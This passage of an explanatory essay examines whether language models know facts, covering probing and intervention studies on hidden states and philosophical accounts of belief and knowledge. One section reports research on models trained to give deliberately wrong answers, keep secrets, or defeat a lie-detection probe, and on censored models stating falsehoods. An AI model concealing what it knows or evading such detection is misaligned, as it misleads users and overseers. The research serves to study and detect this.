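They also trained a control probe on the same candidates, but with a random candidate labelled as correct. The table shows percentages of failures for four of the models. The last two rows give the results of an intervention that raises the right token's score.

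| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable with the logit lens | 27.2 | 36.0 | 25.8 | 38.5 |
| Readable with the tuned reader | 38.5 | 42.5 | 40.2 | 41.7 |
| Readable with the trained probe | 28.1 | 30.2 | 29.3 | 30.6 |
| Readable with the control probe | 13.9 | 12.6 | 14.9 | 10.0 |
| First token right after the intervention | 82.7 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 87.0 |
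| Full answer right after the intervention | 30.5 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 33.9 |

The answer can be read from the hidden states in roughly a quarter to two fifths of the failures, depending on the model and the reader. The readers often succeed on different failures, and all three succeed on only 10–16% of all failures.

The control probe shows that the training procedure alone doesn't produce the trained probe's results. It can't rule out that the trained probe learned which answers are common, because random labels remove that information too. A better control for this would shuffle the right answers between questions, so that each answer stays as common as before. Ruscio and Thompson point out that their control doesn't do this.

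### Raising the score of the right answer

Ruscio and Thompson intervened by moving the final hidden state towards the right token until that token's support matched the median for questions the model had answered correctly. In the Toledo example, this might raise "Punta" from 9 to 13, enough to beat "Bel" at 11 but not a rival at 14. Across the eight models, the intervention put the right token first in 83–92% of failures. A random change of the same size did so in less than 1%. Adjusting only the rival's support to its usual level in successful cases did so in 3–8%.

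The researchers supplied the direction of the right token, and a large enough push towards any other town would make the model name that town instead. The result therefore doesn't mean that the models almost gave the right answer in 83–92% of cases.

Ruscio and Thompson paired failures where the answer was readable from the hidden states with unreadable failures that had similar margins. When the logit lens was used to read the answers, the intervention recovered the readable failures less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear in five. We would expect the opposite if readable answers only needed a little more support.

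The model's general bias toward some tokens explains part of the problem. In 67–82% of failures, the average final state already gave the wrong token a higher score than the correct one, and tokens that are common in text tended to score higher in that state. But when Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction associated with frequency, they recovered at most 5.4% of the answers.

Most full answers were still wrong after the intervention, even when the first token was right. "Punta" can also begin "Punta Arenas" or "Punta Cana", and the model has to generate the next token without further help. The first-token results therefore make these models look closer to answering correctly than they were.

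Ruscio and Thompson claim only that a named reader can decode the right token under stated conditions. They decline to describe this readability as belief or knowledge.

The researchers also corrected an earlier version of the study, which had applied the model's final normalisation, a rescaling step before the output scores, twice. The resulting scores matched Qwen 2.5 3B's own top choice in only 16% of cases. The earlier version had concluded that raising the right answer's score almost never helped this model, but in the corrected experiments doing so worked for 90.7% of failures. The researchers also changed the prompts and the selection of questions, so the double normalisation may not explain the whole difference. They withdrew their classification of models by whether they give the right answer too little support or a rival too much, and now make this distinction for individual questions.

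### Errors despite knowledge

Simhi and colleagues (2024) found that models can answer a question correctly six times and still get it wrong in a new setting. For each question, they took one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5, each after three solved examples. If all six answers were wrong, they concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. They set aside questions with a mix of right and wrong answers.

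Besides the prompts that asked for factual answers or contained false answers, two more were designed to induce errors. One imitated different people asking for help. The other contained spelling mistakes and described a student who only needs to pass a test. On the known questions, which had been answered correctly all six times, the error rate was 4–14% for the prompts without false answers. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had answered "polar bear" when asked for the national animal of Greenland, but it switched to "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful.

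The instruction may not have caused the switch. The milder prompts contained only one solved example instead of three, which could have affected the answers. Six correct answers may also overstate how reliably a model knew some of the facts. A model that gives the right answer in 90% of samples still has a 59% chance of getting five samples right in a row.

A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more natural prompts and still found errors on 4–11% of known questions. It also tested the distinction between known and unknown by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal states while the model answers. The researchers computed the vector from the average difference between correct and incorrect cases. On trivia questions, steering corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions and 5–7% of those on unknown ones.

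They argue that steering adds no facts, so it can help only where the model already knows the answer. The gap supports their classification, but steering could also improve guesses. A model that has just given the right answer six times is probably close to giving it again, so almost any disturbance might restore some of these answers. It would be useful to know how many of them a random vector of the same size corrects.

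The follow-up also examined confident errors, which *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had described. Of the errors on known questions, 9–43% were made with high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty. The same questions produced confident errors under different prompts more often than chance would predict. If we sampled repeatedly under one of those prompts, we might see the same wrong answer nearly every time and conclude that the model lacks a fact it had stated six times under another prompt.

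*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a related failure with questions that ask a model to choose between two scientists. To answer, the model needs one fact that supports the right candidate and another that rules out the wrong one. In one setting, a Claude model answered separate questions about both facts correctly in 76.3% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 60.7% of all its errors. The figures imply an error rate of about 40%, roughly twice as high, when the model had missed at least one of the facts.

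### Models trained to answer wrongly

In all these studies, researchers have to infer what the model knows. They can avoid much of this uncertainty by training a model to give wrong answers in one context and right answers in another.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For instance, when the prompt contained "Bob", a model had to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. A tester who saw only the "Bob" answers might conclude that the model couldn't add.

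Middle-layer probes trained on "Alice" prompts usually still indicated the truth when applied to "Bob" prompts. Probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's false answers instead. On questions harder than those used in training, the best method had an AUROC of 0.79. A probe that reproduced the "Bob" answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers with "Alice" scored 0.87, so the method recovered about three quarters of the gap between them.

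In other experiments, the model is trained to keep a secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a word without saying it, and recovered the word from its internal states. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to other secrets, but acknowledges that the hints sometimes make the word easy to guess. In such cases, we can tell from the hints alone that the model has the information.

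Researchers can train a model to keep a secret, but this may produce unusual behaviour. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. These models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen Square protests, for example, but sometimes answer correctly. One model gave 26% of the relevant facts in ten responses per question, and 73% after further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects. The further training data contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have already learned most of them, though it could have inferred some.

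*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) compared models that conceal an answer with models that have undergone unlearning. Its method uses hidden states to pick the multiple-choice option that the model seems to recognise. When a version of Gemma 2 9B had learned to answer wrongly on purpose, the method found the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 30% on questions the model didn't know. In a separate test, unlearning reduced the method's accuracy from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions.

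Reading the correct answer from a model's hidden states is evidence that its wrong answer conceals something, but failing to read it doesn't prove that the model lacks the answer. After Dingeto trained a model to defeat the method, readings for answers it could still give in another context fell to the level for answers it didn't know. The method also can't distinguish a fact that unlearning has erased from one the model never had. A little further training can restore some of the ability lost to unlearning, so the parameters may store information that doesn't show up in the hidden states.

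These experiments show that a model can give a wrong answer even when it has the right information. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens in ordinary errors, because researchers or developers trained these models to withhold the information.

### Present, used and expressed

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes.

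Ruscio and Thompson studied cases where a model answered wrongly even though the right answer could be read from its hidden states. They removed the direction of the right token at the layer where that token was easiest to read. This lowered the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. The models therefore seem to have used information about the right answer even when they gave a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson treat this result as provisional because they matched some records by question text and may have mixed up repeated questions.

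Dingeto also tested the reverse by adding the signal for a recognised answer to a wrong option. This made Gemma choose that option in 18.9% of cases, compared with 0.5% for random directions, so the signal affects the answer but usually doesn't determine it.

A model may also use information without being able to turn it into an answer under the current prompt. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases per model in which one prompt format led to the right answer and another to a wrong one. When they copied the hidden state from the successful run into the failing run just before the late layers, the model produced the right first token in 56–89% of cases. Copying a state from a different question did so in at most 12%. The late layers could therefore produce the right token, but the hidden state they received under the failing prompt didn't support it enough. Thinking before answering may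 sometimes help for the same reason, by creating a context that makes the fact easier to recall.

PaLM 2-S can use what it has learned about Toledo District to answer correctly, since it outputs "Punta Gorda" after one set of examples. When it outputs "Belmopan" after another set, the right answer may have reached the last position but scored lower than "Belmopan", or it may never have reached that position. The output is the same in both cases, but a probe at the last position could find "Punta" only in the first case.

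## Is knowing a disposition to answer or an internal state that explains the answer?

We may reach different verdicts on whether PaLM 2-S knows the capital of Toledo District depending on whether we count its answers or read its hidden states. Philosophers disagreed about people in a similar way long before language models existed. Some hold that to believe something is to be disposed to speak, act and reason in certain ways. Others hold that a belief is an internal state that causes such behaviour. They mostly discuss belief rather than knowledge because, on the traditional analysis, anyone who knows something also believes it.

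### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, compares mental properties to the brittleness of glass. Calling a glass brittle means only that it would break if something struck it, which may never happen. Ryle thinks that we describe minds in much the same way, without referring to hidden events behind the behaviour.

But belief can show in many more ways than brittleness can. People who believe that the earth is round rarely repeat it to themselves, and if they did but failed to draw the right conclusions from it, we would doubt that they believed it. Ryle gives the example of a skater who insists that the ice will hold but keeps to the edge and calls his children away from the middle.

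A soldier who hits the bull's-eye may have been lucky. To find out, we watch how he shoots when the wind or the range changes, and we listen to the advice he gives his neighbour. By this standard, SliCK's 170 answers about Toledo District are a narrow test, like 170 shots from the same spot in nearly the same wind. A broader test would also check whether the model can name the district when given the town, and whether it rejects Belmopan when someone suggests it as the answer.

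In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Schwitzgebel describes two standard objections to defining belief by behaviour. People who believe that it will rain take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and think an umbrella will help, so a definition of their belief has to mention other beliefs and desires. A belief may also never show in behaviour, as when a Muscovite in 1937 privately thinks Stalin's purges are wrong. The models that answer falsely when a prompt contains the name "Bob" raise the same difficulty, because their answers depend on more than what they have learned about the question.

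Schwitzgebel's own account avoids these objections because it doesn't reduce belief to outward behaviour, but also includes dispositions to think and feel in certain ways. Each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of typical dispositions, and someone who matches it only partly is in between believing and not believing. PaLM 2-S might be such a case, since it answers "Punta Gorda" after some sets of examples and "Belmopan" after others. On this view, once we have described when it gives each answer, there is no further fact about whether it really believes that Punta Gorda is the capital.

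Moore and Botterill (2023) argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that these changes don't rescue the dispositional account. They also dispute Schwitzgebel's claim that it handles in-between cases better than its rivals. A defender of internal states could say, for example, that a person has stored a fact but can recall it only in some situations. That would explain the mixed behaviour, whereas the stereotype only describes it.

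Daniel Dennett also ties belief to patterns of behaviour, but his test is whether attributing beliefs helps an observer predict them. We could predict a chess computer's moves from physics or from its program, but it is often easier to treat the machine as a rational player that wants to protect its queen. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and he holds that the machine has beliefs if the stance reveals patterns we would otherwise miss.

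For Toledo District, the intentional stance doesn't help much. If we credit PaLM 2-S with the belief that Punta Gorda is the capital, we predict its answers correctly after some sets of examples and wrongly after others. If we credit it with the belief that the capital is Belmopan, we get the second group right and the first wrong. Dennett accepts that two interpretations can be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which belief the system has.

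### Belief as a stored representation

According to Jerry Fodor, a person believes something if they have an internal representation of it that plays the right role in their thinking, which includes being ready for use when they draw conclusions or decide what to do. Philosophers sometimes say, metaphorically, that the representation is in the person's "belief box". In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel describes this view, representationalism, as probably the dominant one, although he rejects it.

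Fodor's main argument starts from the observation that people who can think one thought can usually think related ones. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi, for example, can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. This makes sense if thoughts consist of parts that can be rearranged, but would be a strange coincidence if every thought were a separate, unstructured state. Fodor concludes that we think in sentences of an inner language. The argument supports some kind of structure, but it doesn't have to be a language, since a map that can show a river north of a mountain can also show the mountain north of the river.

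The reversal curse doesn't show that language models lack such structure, because Fodor's argument is about two different thoughts, while a reversal test involves a single fact queried from the other end. A model could have a structured representation of who directed a film but be able to reach it only through the director's name, just as a library catalogue sorted by author is little help to someone who remembers only the title. Still, a representation that the model can reach from only one side is less useful for drawing conclusions, so it plays the role of a belief less well.

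On Fred Dretske's version of representationalism, an internal state represents a fact only if its function is to indicate that fact, so correlation isn't enough. For example, some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down towards water with less oxygen. On Dretske's view, the magnets represent that direction because indicating it is their function. A successful probe shows only that a hidden state correlates with the answer. To establish that the state represents the answer, we would also have to show what it does in the model.

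### A machine that looks up every reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the appeal of the dispositional view with the example of Rudolfo, an alien who comes to Earth and starts following American football. If he behaves like everyone else, it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we have no idea what is inside his head.

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine meant as a counterexample to the view that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say to it. He states the view in terms of capacities rather than dispositions to make it harder to refute, because someone who is paralysed or pretends to be stupid isn't disposed to reply sensibly but still has the capacity to.

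A team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side makes sense throughout. The list is finite because a person can type only so many strings of letters in an hour. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, it looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

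Block's argument has two premises:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types.
2. The machine isn't intelligent.

It follows that the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces its replies also matters. Block supports the second premise by saying that all the cleverness in the conversation comes from the programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

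The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. This is a good reply, but behavioural tests can still be evidence of intelligence. If no real machine could pass a long and varied conversational test by looking up replies, a real machine that passes must be doing something else.

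Another objection is that the machine works only for conversations up to a fixed length. Block points out that people have a limit too, because they die. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami challenges the argument more directly, claiming that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

A program can easily look up answers about single facts, even if looking up replies for whole conversations may be impossible. If it printed "Punta Gorda" whenever a prompt ended with the Toledo question, it would get all 170 answers right, and SliCK would label the fact HighlyKnown. With four such rules, it could also pass the four questions that Calderon and colleagues ask about each fact. We might say that the program contains the fact as an encyclopedia does, but few people would say that it knows anything.

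PaLM 2-S is not a program of this kind, but it could have memorised a particular question and answer from a quiz website. A good test would therefore include follow-up questions that nobody is likely to have written down, such as whether someone driving from Belmopan to the capital of Toledo District would be heading north or south. The more varied the questions the model answers correctly, the less plausible it is that it memorised all the answers.

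### Can someone know a fact without believing it?

In 1966, the philosopher Colin Radford imagined a French Canadian called Jean who insists that he knows no English history. As Ambardekar retells it in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, a man called Tom quizzes Jean, who needs some prompting. Jean thinks he is guessing, but many of his answers are right, including that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. Surprised, he concludes that he must know some English history after all.

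Radford argues that Jean knows Elizabeth died in 1603, because he once learned the date and his answers are too good to be luck. But Jean doesn't believe it, because he has no confidence in the answer. If both claims are true, a person can know something without believing it. David Armstrong replied that the example isn't clear enough to decide the matter, and that we need a theory of knowledge and belief before we can judge it.

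Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, asked students about a similar case. Kate has studied the date of Elizabeth's death, but she panics when the teacher announces that the exam is nearly over. Nothing comes to mind, so she writes "1603", thinking it is a guess. Of 30 students, 87% said Kate knew the date. In another group of 30, only 37% said she believed it. If the two groups had similar opinions, at least half of the students thought Kate knew the date without believing it.

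Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain such answers with a distinction from Ryle, who held that knowing is a capacity to get something right and believing is a tendency. A juggler can have the capacity to keep six balls in the air but drop them on most attempts. Likewise, Kate has the capacity to produce the right date, although at that moment she lacks most of the tendencies that go with believing it.

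Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, argue that Kate does believe it. They say that knowledge only requires the information to be available to her mind, even though she isn't consciously endorsing the date. Her panic temporarily masks this disposition, as packaging can stop a fragile glass from breaking when something hits it. When they repeated the surveys with questions that made this sense of "believe" clear, people's answers again fitted the view that knowledge requires belief.

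Both sides agree that Kate has the date in her memory and that it guided her answer. They mainly disagree about whether to call this belief, so the dispute is partly about the word. Rose and Schaffer's defence also shows how hard it is to do without internal states, because they rely on the memory Kate has kept from her studies to argue that panic has masked her disposition instead of removing it.

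Like Kate, PaLM 2-S gives the right answer only under some conditions. But Kate has a normal state, in which she is calm and can remember the date, while none of the ten sets of examples is the normal one for the model. If the model answered "Punta Gorda" after nine sets, we could say that the tenth had masked its knowledge, but if it did so after only one, we would have to say that nine ordinary prompts had all masked it. Treating knowledge as a capacity avoids this problem, but then one correct answer that isn't a guess may be enough for the model to count as knowing.

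The model also writes "Belmopan", whereas Kate never gives a wrong date. Ben, another character in the survey, is a closer comparison. He reads that a bridge on his way to work is closed, but the next morning he listens to music, misses his turn and drives towards the bridge. Of the respondents, 67% said he knew the bridge was closed and 50% said he believed it, a difference that could be due to chance. We can say Ben knows the bridge is closed because he would remember at once if somebody mentioned it. To support the same claim about PaLM 2-S, we would need to know how easily it corrects itself.

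### What each side can accept as evidence

A dispositionalist has no reason to look only at generated answers, so the division between dispositions and representations doesn't match the division between sampling and probes. A model can also be disposed to pick the right town from a list, give a high P(True) to a correct answer, or draw conclusions from a fact. A model that never writes "Punta Gorda" could still have many of the dispositions that go with believing Punta Gorda is the capital.

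Economists and philosophers also measure belief with bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of paying people for their stated confidence x in a claim. They receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. For someone whose real confidence is p, the expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

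Its derivative with respect to x is 2(p − x), so the best choice is x = p. A person who is 70% confident can expect 79 cents for saying so and only 70 cents for claiming to be certain.

Herrmann and Levinstein object that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. Training can partly replace payment. For instance, the loss that Kadavath and colleagues used for P(IK) also rewards an honest probability. But training changes the model whose beliefs we wanted to measure, and P(IK) predicts whether the model will answer correctly, not how strongly it favours any particular answer.

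Representationalists can't rely on a successful probe alone, because they require a belief to play a role in the model's thinking. Suppose a probe could read "Punta Gorda" from the hidden states, but nothing the model wrote under any prompt depended on that information. Neither Ryle nor Fodor would then have a reason to say that the model believed it. Both could be interested in experiments that test whether altering the hidden states changes the output. They would still disagree about Block's machine, which passes every behavioural test but has the wrong kind of internal process.

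### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein, who had earlier shown that probes fail on negated statements, think we should look for beliefs inside the model. They argue that a model's behaviour gives us little evidence of its beliefs, because the model has no body, makes no long-term plans and only outputs text, whereas researchers can see and alter everything inside it. Their point about behaviour has weakened since 2024, because many models now work as agents on long tasks, which gives us far more behaviour to interpret. But researchers' access to the model's internals is still a reason to look there.

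They propose four conditions, which a representation can meet to different degrees:

- Accuracy: what we read from the representation should mostly be true for questions on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise the representation couldn't help explain why the model performs well.
- Coherence: the readings should fit together. If "Paris is in France" gets 0.9, its negation should get about 0.1, and a rewording should get the same score as the original. The method should also work for combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
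- Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it decides what to output. In one of their examples, a model has to choose what to take out in the rain. If we change its internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should stop choosing the umbrella.

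We can apply these conditions to the probe from *Inside-Out* and to a sampling score, which is the share of a model's answers that are correct.

| Condition | Probe in *Inside-Out* | Sampling score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ranks right answers above wrong ones better than the tested external methods do | Counts only correct answers, so it can't reveal which false beliefs a model has |
| Coherence | Gives "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080 for the same question; not tested on rewordings | Can change with the wording of the question |
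| Uniformity | Trained and tested on the same four relations | The procedure works for any question with a short answer |
| Use | Not tested by changing the hidden states | Does not apply, because the score only summarises outputs |

The probe partly meets the first condition, and we don't know how well it meets the others. The Volvo scores show that we can't treat the probe's output as degrees of belief, but Gekhman and colleagues used it only to rank answers. The scheme doesn't cover the sampling score, which isn't a representation in the model. Sampling could still be evidence of belief if we recorded every answer, because we learn more from nine answers of "Belmopan" and one of "Punta Gorda" than from a score of 10%.

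The conditions also suggest a different way of using probes. *Inside-Out* credits a model with knowledge when the probe picks the right answer. But if a method met all four conditions and picked Belmopan, it might have correctly detected a false belief. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore want to validate a method on true beliefs before using it to look for false ones. A probe trained only to find correct answers can't distinguish the model's false beliefs from the probe's own mistakes, because its training treats both as errors by the probe.

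Uniformity seems the least essential condition for belief. A model could track truth in a different way for each subject, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense. They defend uniformity mainly because without it we couldn't read the model's beliefs about new subjects. There is some evidence that models lack uniformity. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred only between similar tasks, and Herrmann and Levinstein mention a study by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

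They don't require beliefs to be stable over time, because they think a model can have beliefs even if those beliefs change during training. In the experiments by Palit and colleagues, a model stopped recalling facts and later recalled some of them again. The four conditions could be used to assess what the model believed at each stage, but not whether its beliefs should have stayed the same.

### Can a language model have beliefs at all?

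Some philosophers and researchers think all these tests start from a mistake. Murray Shanahan argues that a bare language model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein, who quote him, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet we keep track of the truth about many things because doing so is useful. A model could likewise keep track of truth because that helps it predict text.

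This reply defeats the argument from training, but it doesn't show that any model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say they are open to finding that none do. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also criticises attempts to debunk the idea that language models have minds.

At the other extreme, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) defends the "Whole Hog Thesis" that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent that can know, believe and want things. They start from the everyday observation that it answers questions and makes suggestions, and argue that anything that does this must also have the mental states that normally go with it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with them that traditional philosophical theories contain human-centred assumptions, but finds that Cappelen and Dever leave some important questions unexplored.

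Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that ChatGPT knows things, we would still need a way to find out which things it knows. PaLM 2-S always answers the Toledo question, but it sometimes names one town and sometimes another, so we can't tell which town it believes is the capital just from the fact that it answers.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Céline Budding proposes a more limited kind of knowledge called tacit knowledge, which people have of grammar rules they follow but can't state. Budding uses Martin Davies's definition, which requires the same internal state to cause a system's success across a whole group of related cases. This is a reason to deny that a look-up table has tacit knowledge, since it has a separate entry for each question. To apply the definition to Toledo District, we would have to find out whether the same part of the model's processing is responsible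 when it names the capital, identifies the district Punta Gorda is in and gives directions to the town.

David Chalmers proposes a larger goal, "thought logging", in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It would use a description of a model's computations, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, to list what the model believes, wants and so on at each moment. Further versions would also record the model's reasons or the mechanisms behind each attitude. Chalmers notes that we can do this for humans only in a limited way, mostly from their behaviour. A thought log for the Toledo question would need a rule for what to record when a model's hidden states contain both "Punta Gorda" and "Belmopan". Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use could help, because it requires checking how each of these affects the answer.

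### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance offers another way to describe a model that answers correctly only under some prompts. He holds that our mechanisms for understanding language can handle sentences of any length, and that we lose track of very long ones because of limited memory, distraction and other interference. Similarly, we could say that a model has the competence to name the capital of Toledo District, but that some prompts interfere with its performance.

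Block discusses this distinction because someone could use it to defend the behavioural definition of intelligence. Without limits on memory and lifespan, a person could continue a conversation forever, while Block's machine would reach the end of its list. He replies that this idealisation depends on a theory of the mind's components. We have to separate the language mechanisms from memory before we can imagine giving them unlimited memory, and the two may be too closely connected for that separation to make sense.

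The same problem arises with a language model. The solved examples in a prompt change the hidden states from which the model computes its answer, rather than only disturbing a finished answer. But researchers have made some progress in separating the stages of recall. Ruscio and Thompson, for example, copied hidden states between runs and found evidence that some failures begin before the late layers.

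Without evidence of this kind, the distinction makes it too easy to defend a claim of knowledge. If we blame every wrong answer on interference and credit every right one to competence, no result can count against the claim. Prompts can also help a model succeed. Suppose PaLM 2-S answers "Punta Gorda" only after examples that give Belmopan as the capital of Belize and other towns as the capitals of other Belizean districts. The examples may have helped by ruling out wrong answers. If so, we should discount the success, just as we would discount a failure caused by a misleading prompt.

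## Does a correct answer need a justification to count as knowledge?

If PaLM 2-S answered "Punta Gorda" after every set of examples, and a probe also ranked the town first, the model would pass both kinds of test. Most philosophers who study knowledge would still ask why it gives the right answer, because an answer can be right by luck.

For some purposes, a correct answer can count as knowledge without a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes a "lightweight" sense of knowing that requires only true belief. Someone who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just want the number who would answer "Vienna". Tests of language models mostly measure knowledge in this sense. But most philosophers who accept the lightweight sense think there is also a stronger one.

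### Justified true belief and Gettier cases

The best-known definition of the stronger sense has three conditions. A person S knows a proposition p if and only if:

1. p is true,
2. S believes p, and
3. S is justified in believing p.

The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. If someone flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails, they don't know that it will, even if it does. Philosophers disagree about what justification is. Internalists think it depends only on the person's mental states, such as their evidence. Externalists also count other things, such as how reliably the person forms beliefs of that kind.

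In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued that truth, belief and justification are not enough for knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but he doesn't know it. His evidence was about Jones, while the conclusion is true because of facts about Smith.

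An obvious way to repair the definition is to require that the person didn't infer the belief from anything false. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar situation in language models, which sometimes state a false fact while thinking and then answer correctly. If the model inferred its answer from the false fact, it didn't know the answer under the repaired definition. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a related pattern, correct actions with incorrect explanations, as epistemic luck. But a model might also recall the right answer directly and write something false about it, in which case the answer wouldn't be lucky.

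The repair doesn't work for Gettier cases that involve no inference. For example, James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes that there is a dog there. He is looking at a perfect robot copy, but a real dog is hidden nearby.

### Attempts to exclude luck

Under Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a belief must come from a process that mostly produces true beliefs to count as knowledge. The believer doesn't need reasons, so animals can have knowledge, and perhaps language models can too. But a reliable process may not be enough. In an example Goldman used himself, Henry drives through a county full of fake barns that look real from the road, and happens to look at the only real one. His eyesight is reliable and his belief that it's a barn is true, yet most people would say he doesn't know it.

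Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, drops justification and requires a true belief to meet two further conditions:

- If p were not true, S would not believe p.
- If p were true, S would believe p.

A belief that meets both conditions "tracks the truth". Henry's doesn't, because if he hadn't been looking at a real barn, he would probably have been looking at a fake one and would have believed the same thing. The second condition also covers slightly different situations in which p is still true, so a true belief can fail it. Suppose newspapers correctly report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it, and someone who misses the denials goes on believing the dictator is dead. Nozick thinks this person doesn't know it, because reading the denials would have changed their mind.

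Saul Kripke showed that tracking can give strange results. If all the fake barns are green and the real ones are red, Henry's belief that he sees a red barn tracks the truth, but his belief that he sees a barn does not.

Many philosophers now prefer a condition called safety. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, a subject S knows a truth p only if S could not easily have believed p falsely. Ernest Sosa requires p to be true in all nearby possible situations in which S believes it. Duncan Pritchard's version, quoted in *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012), requires p to be true in nearly all nearby situations in which S forms the belief in the same way.

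It is hard to say which situations are nearby. In an example by Juan Comesaña, Judy gives party guests the right directions, but the host will move the party if Judy sees Michael. One guest, who almost came in a realistic Michael costume, gets the right directions but could easily have got wrong ones. We can say that he doesn't know where the party is, or that the situation with the costume isn't near enough to count.

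Virtue accounts hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is true because of the believer's ability. Sosa compares this to archery. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Linda Zagzebski similarly defines knowledge as belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue.

Zagzebski also gives a recipe for constructing counterexamples to most definitions of knowledge that add a condition to justified true belief. We start with a belief that is justified and meets the added condition but is false, then change the story so that luck makes it true. For example, Mary mistakes her husband's brother for her husband and concludes that her husband is in the living room. By chance, he is there too, but she hasn't seen him. The recipe works unless the added condition guarantees that the belief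 is true.

Timothy Williamson thinks the search for a definition of knowledge is a mistake. In *Where Did It Come From?* (Williamson, 2022), he recalls that even as a student he saw the cycle of definitions and counterexamples as a "degenerating research programme". He holds that knowing is a mental state in its own right, not a combination of belief and other parts, though it still has necessary conditions, including truth and safety.

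### Five definitions applied to a platypus

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translated five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that a language model could meet. They drew on Nozick, Williamson, Zagzebski, J. L. Austin and Crispin Sartwell, who holds that knowledge is simply true belief. Their paper, *Defining Knowledge*, counts a model as believing p if it has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives.

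They illustrated the differences with a version of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to follow instructions, asking it whether platypuses are mammals.

| Name in the paper | Philosopher credited | A model knows p if | Does Llama know that platypuses are mammals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge | Sartwell | p is true, and the model believes p, everything that follows from p, and nothing that implies p is false | No |
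| j-knowledge | Nozick | p is true, the model believes p, and its belief or inference is partly interpretable | Yes |
| g-knowledge | Williamson | the model's "knowledge bank" includes p | No verdict |
| v-knowledge | Zagzebski | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | No verdict |
| p-knowledge | Austin | the model probably tb-knows p and the relevant facts that follow from it | Yes |

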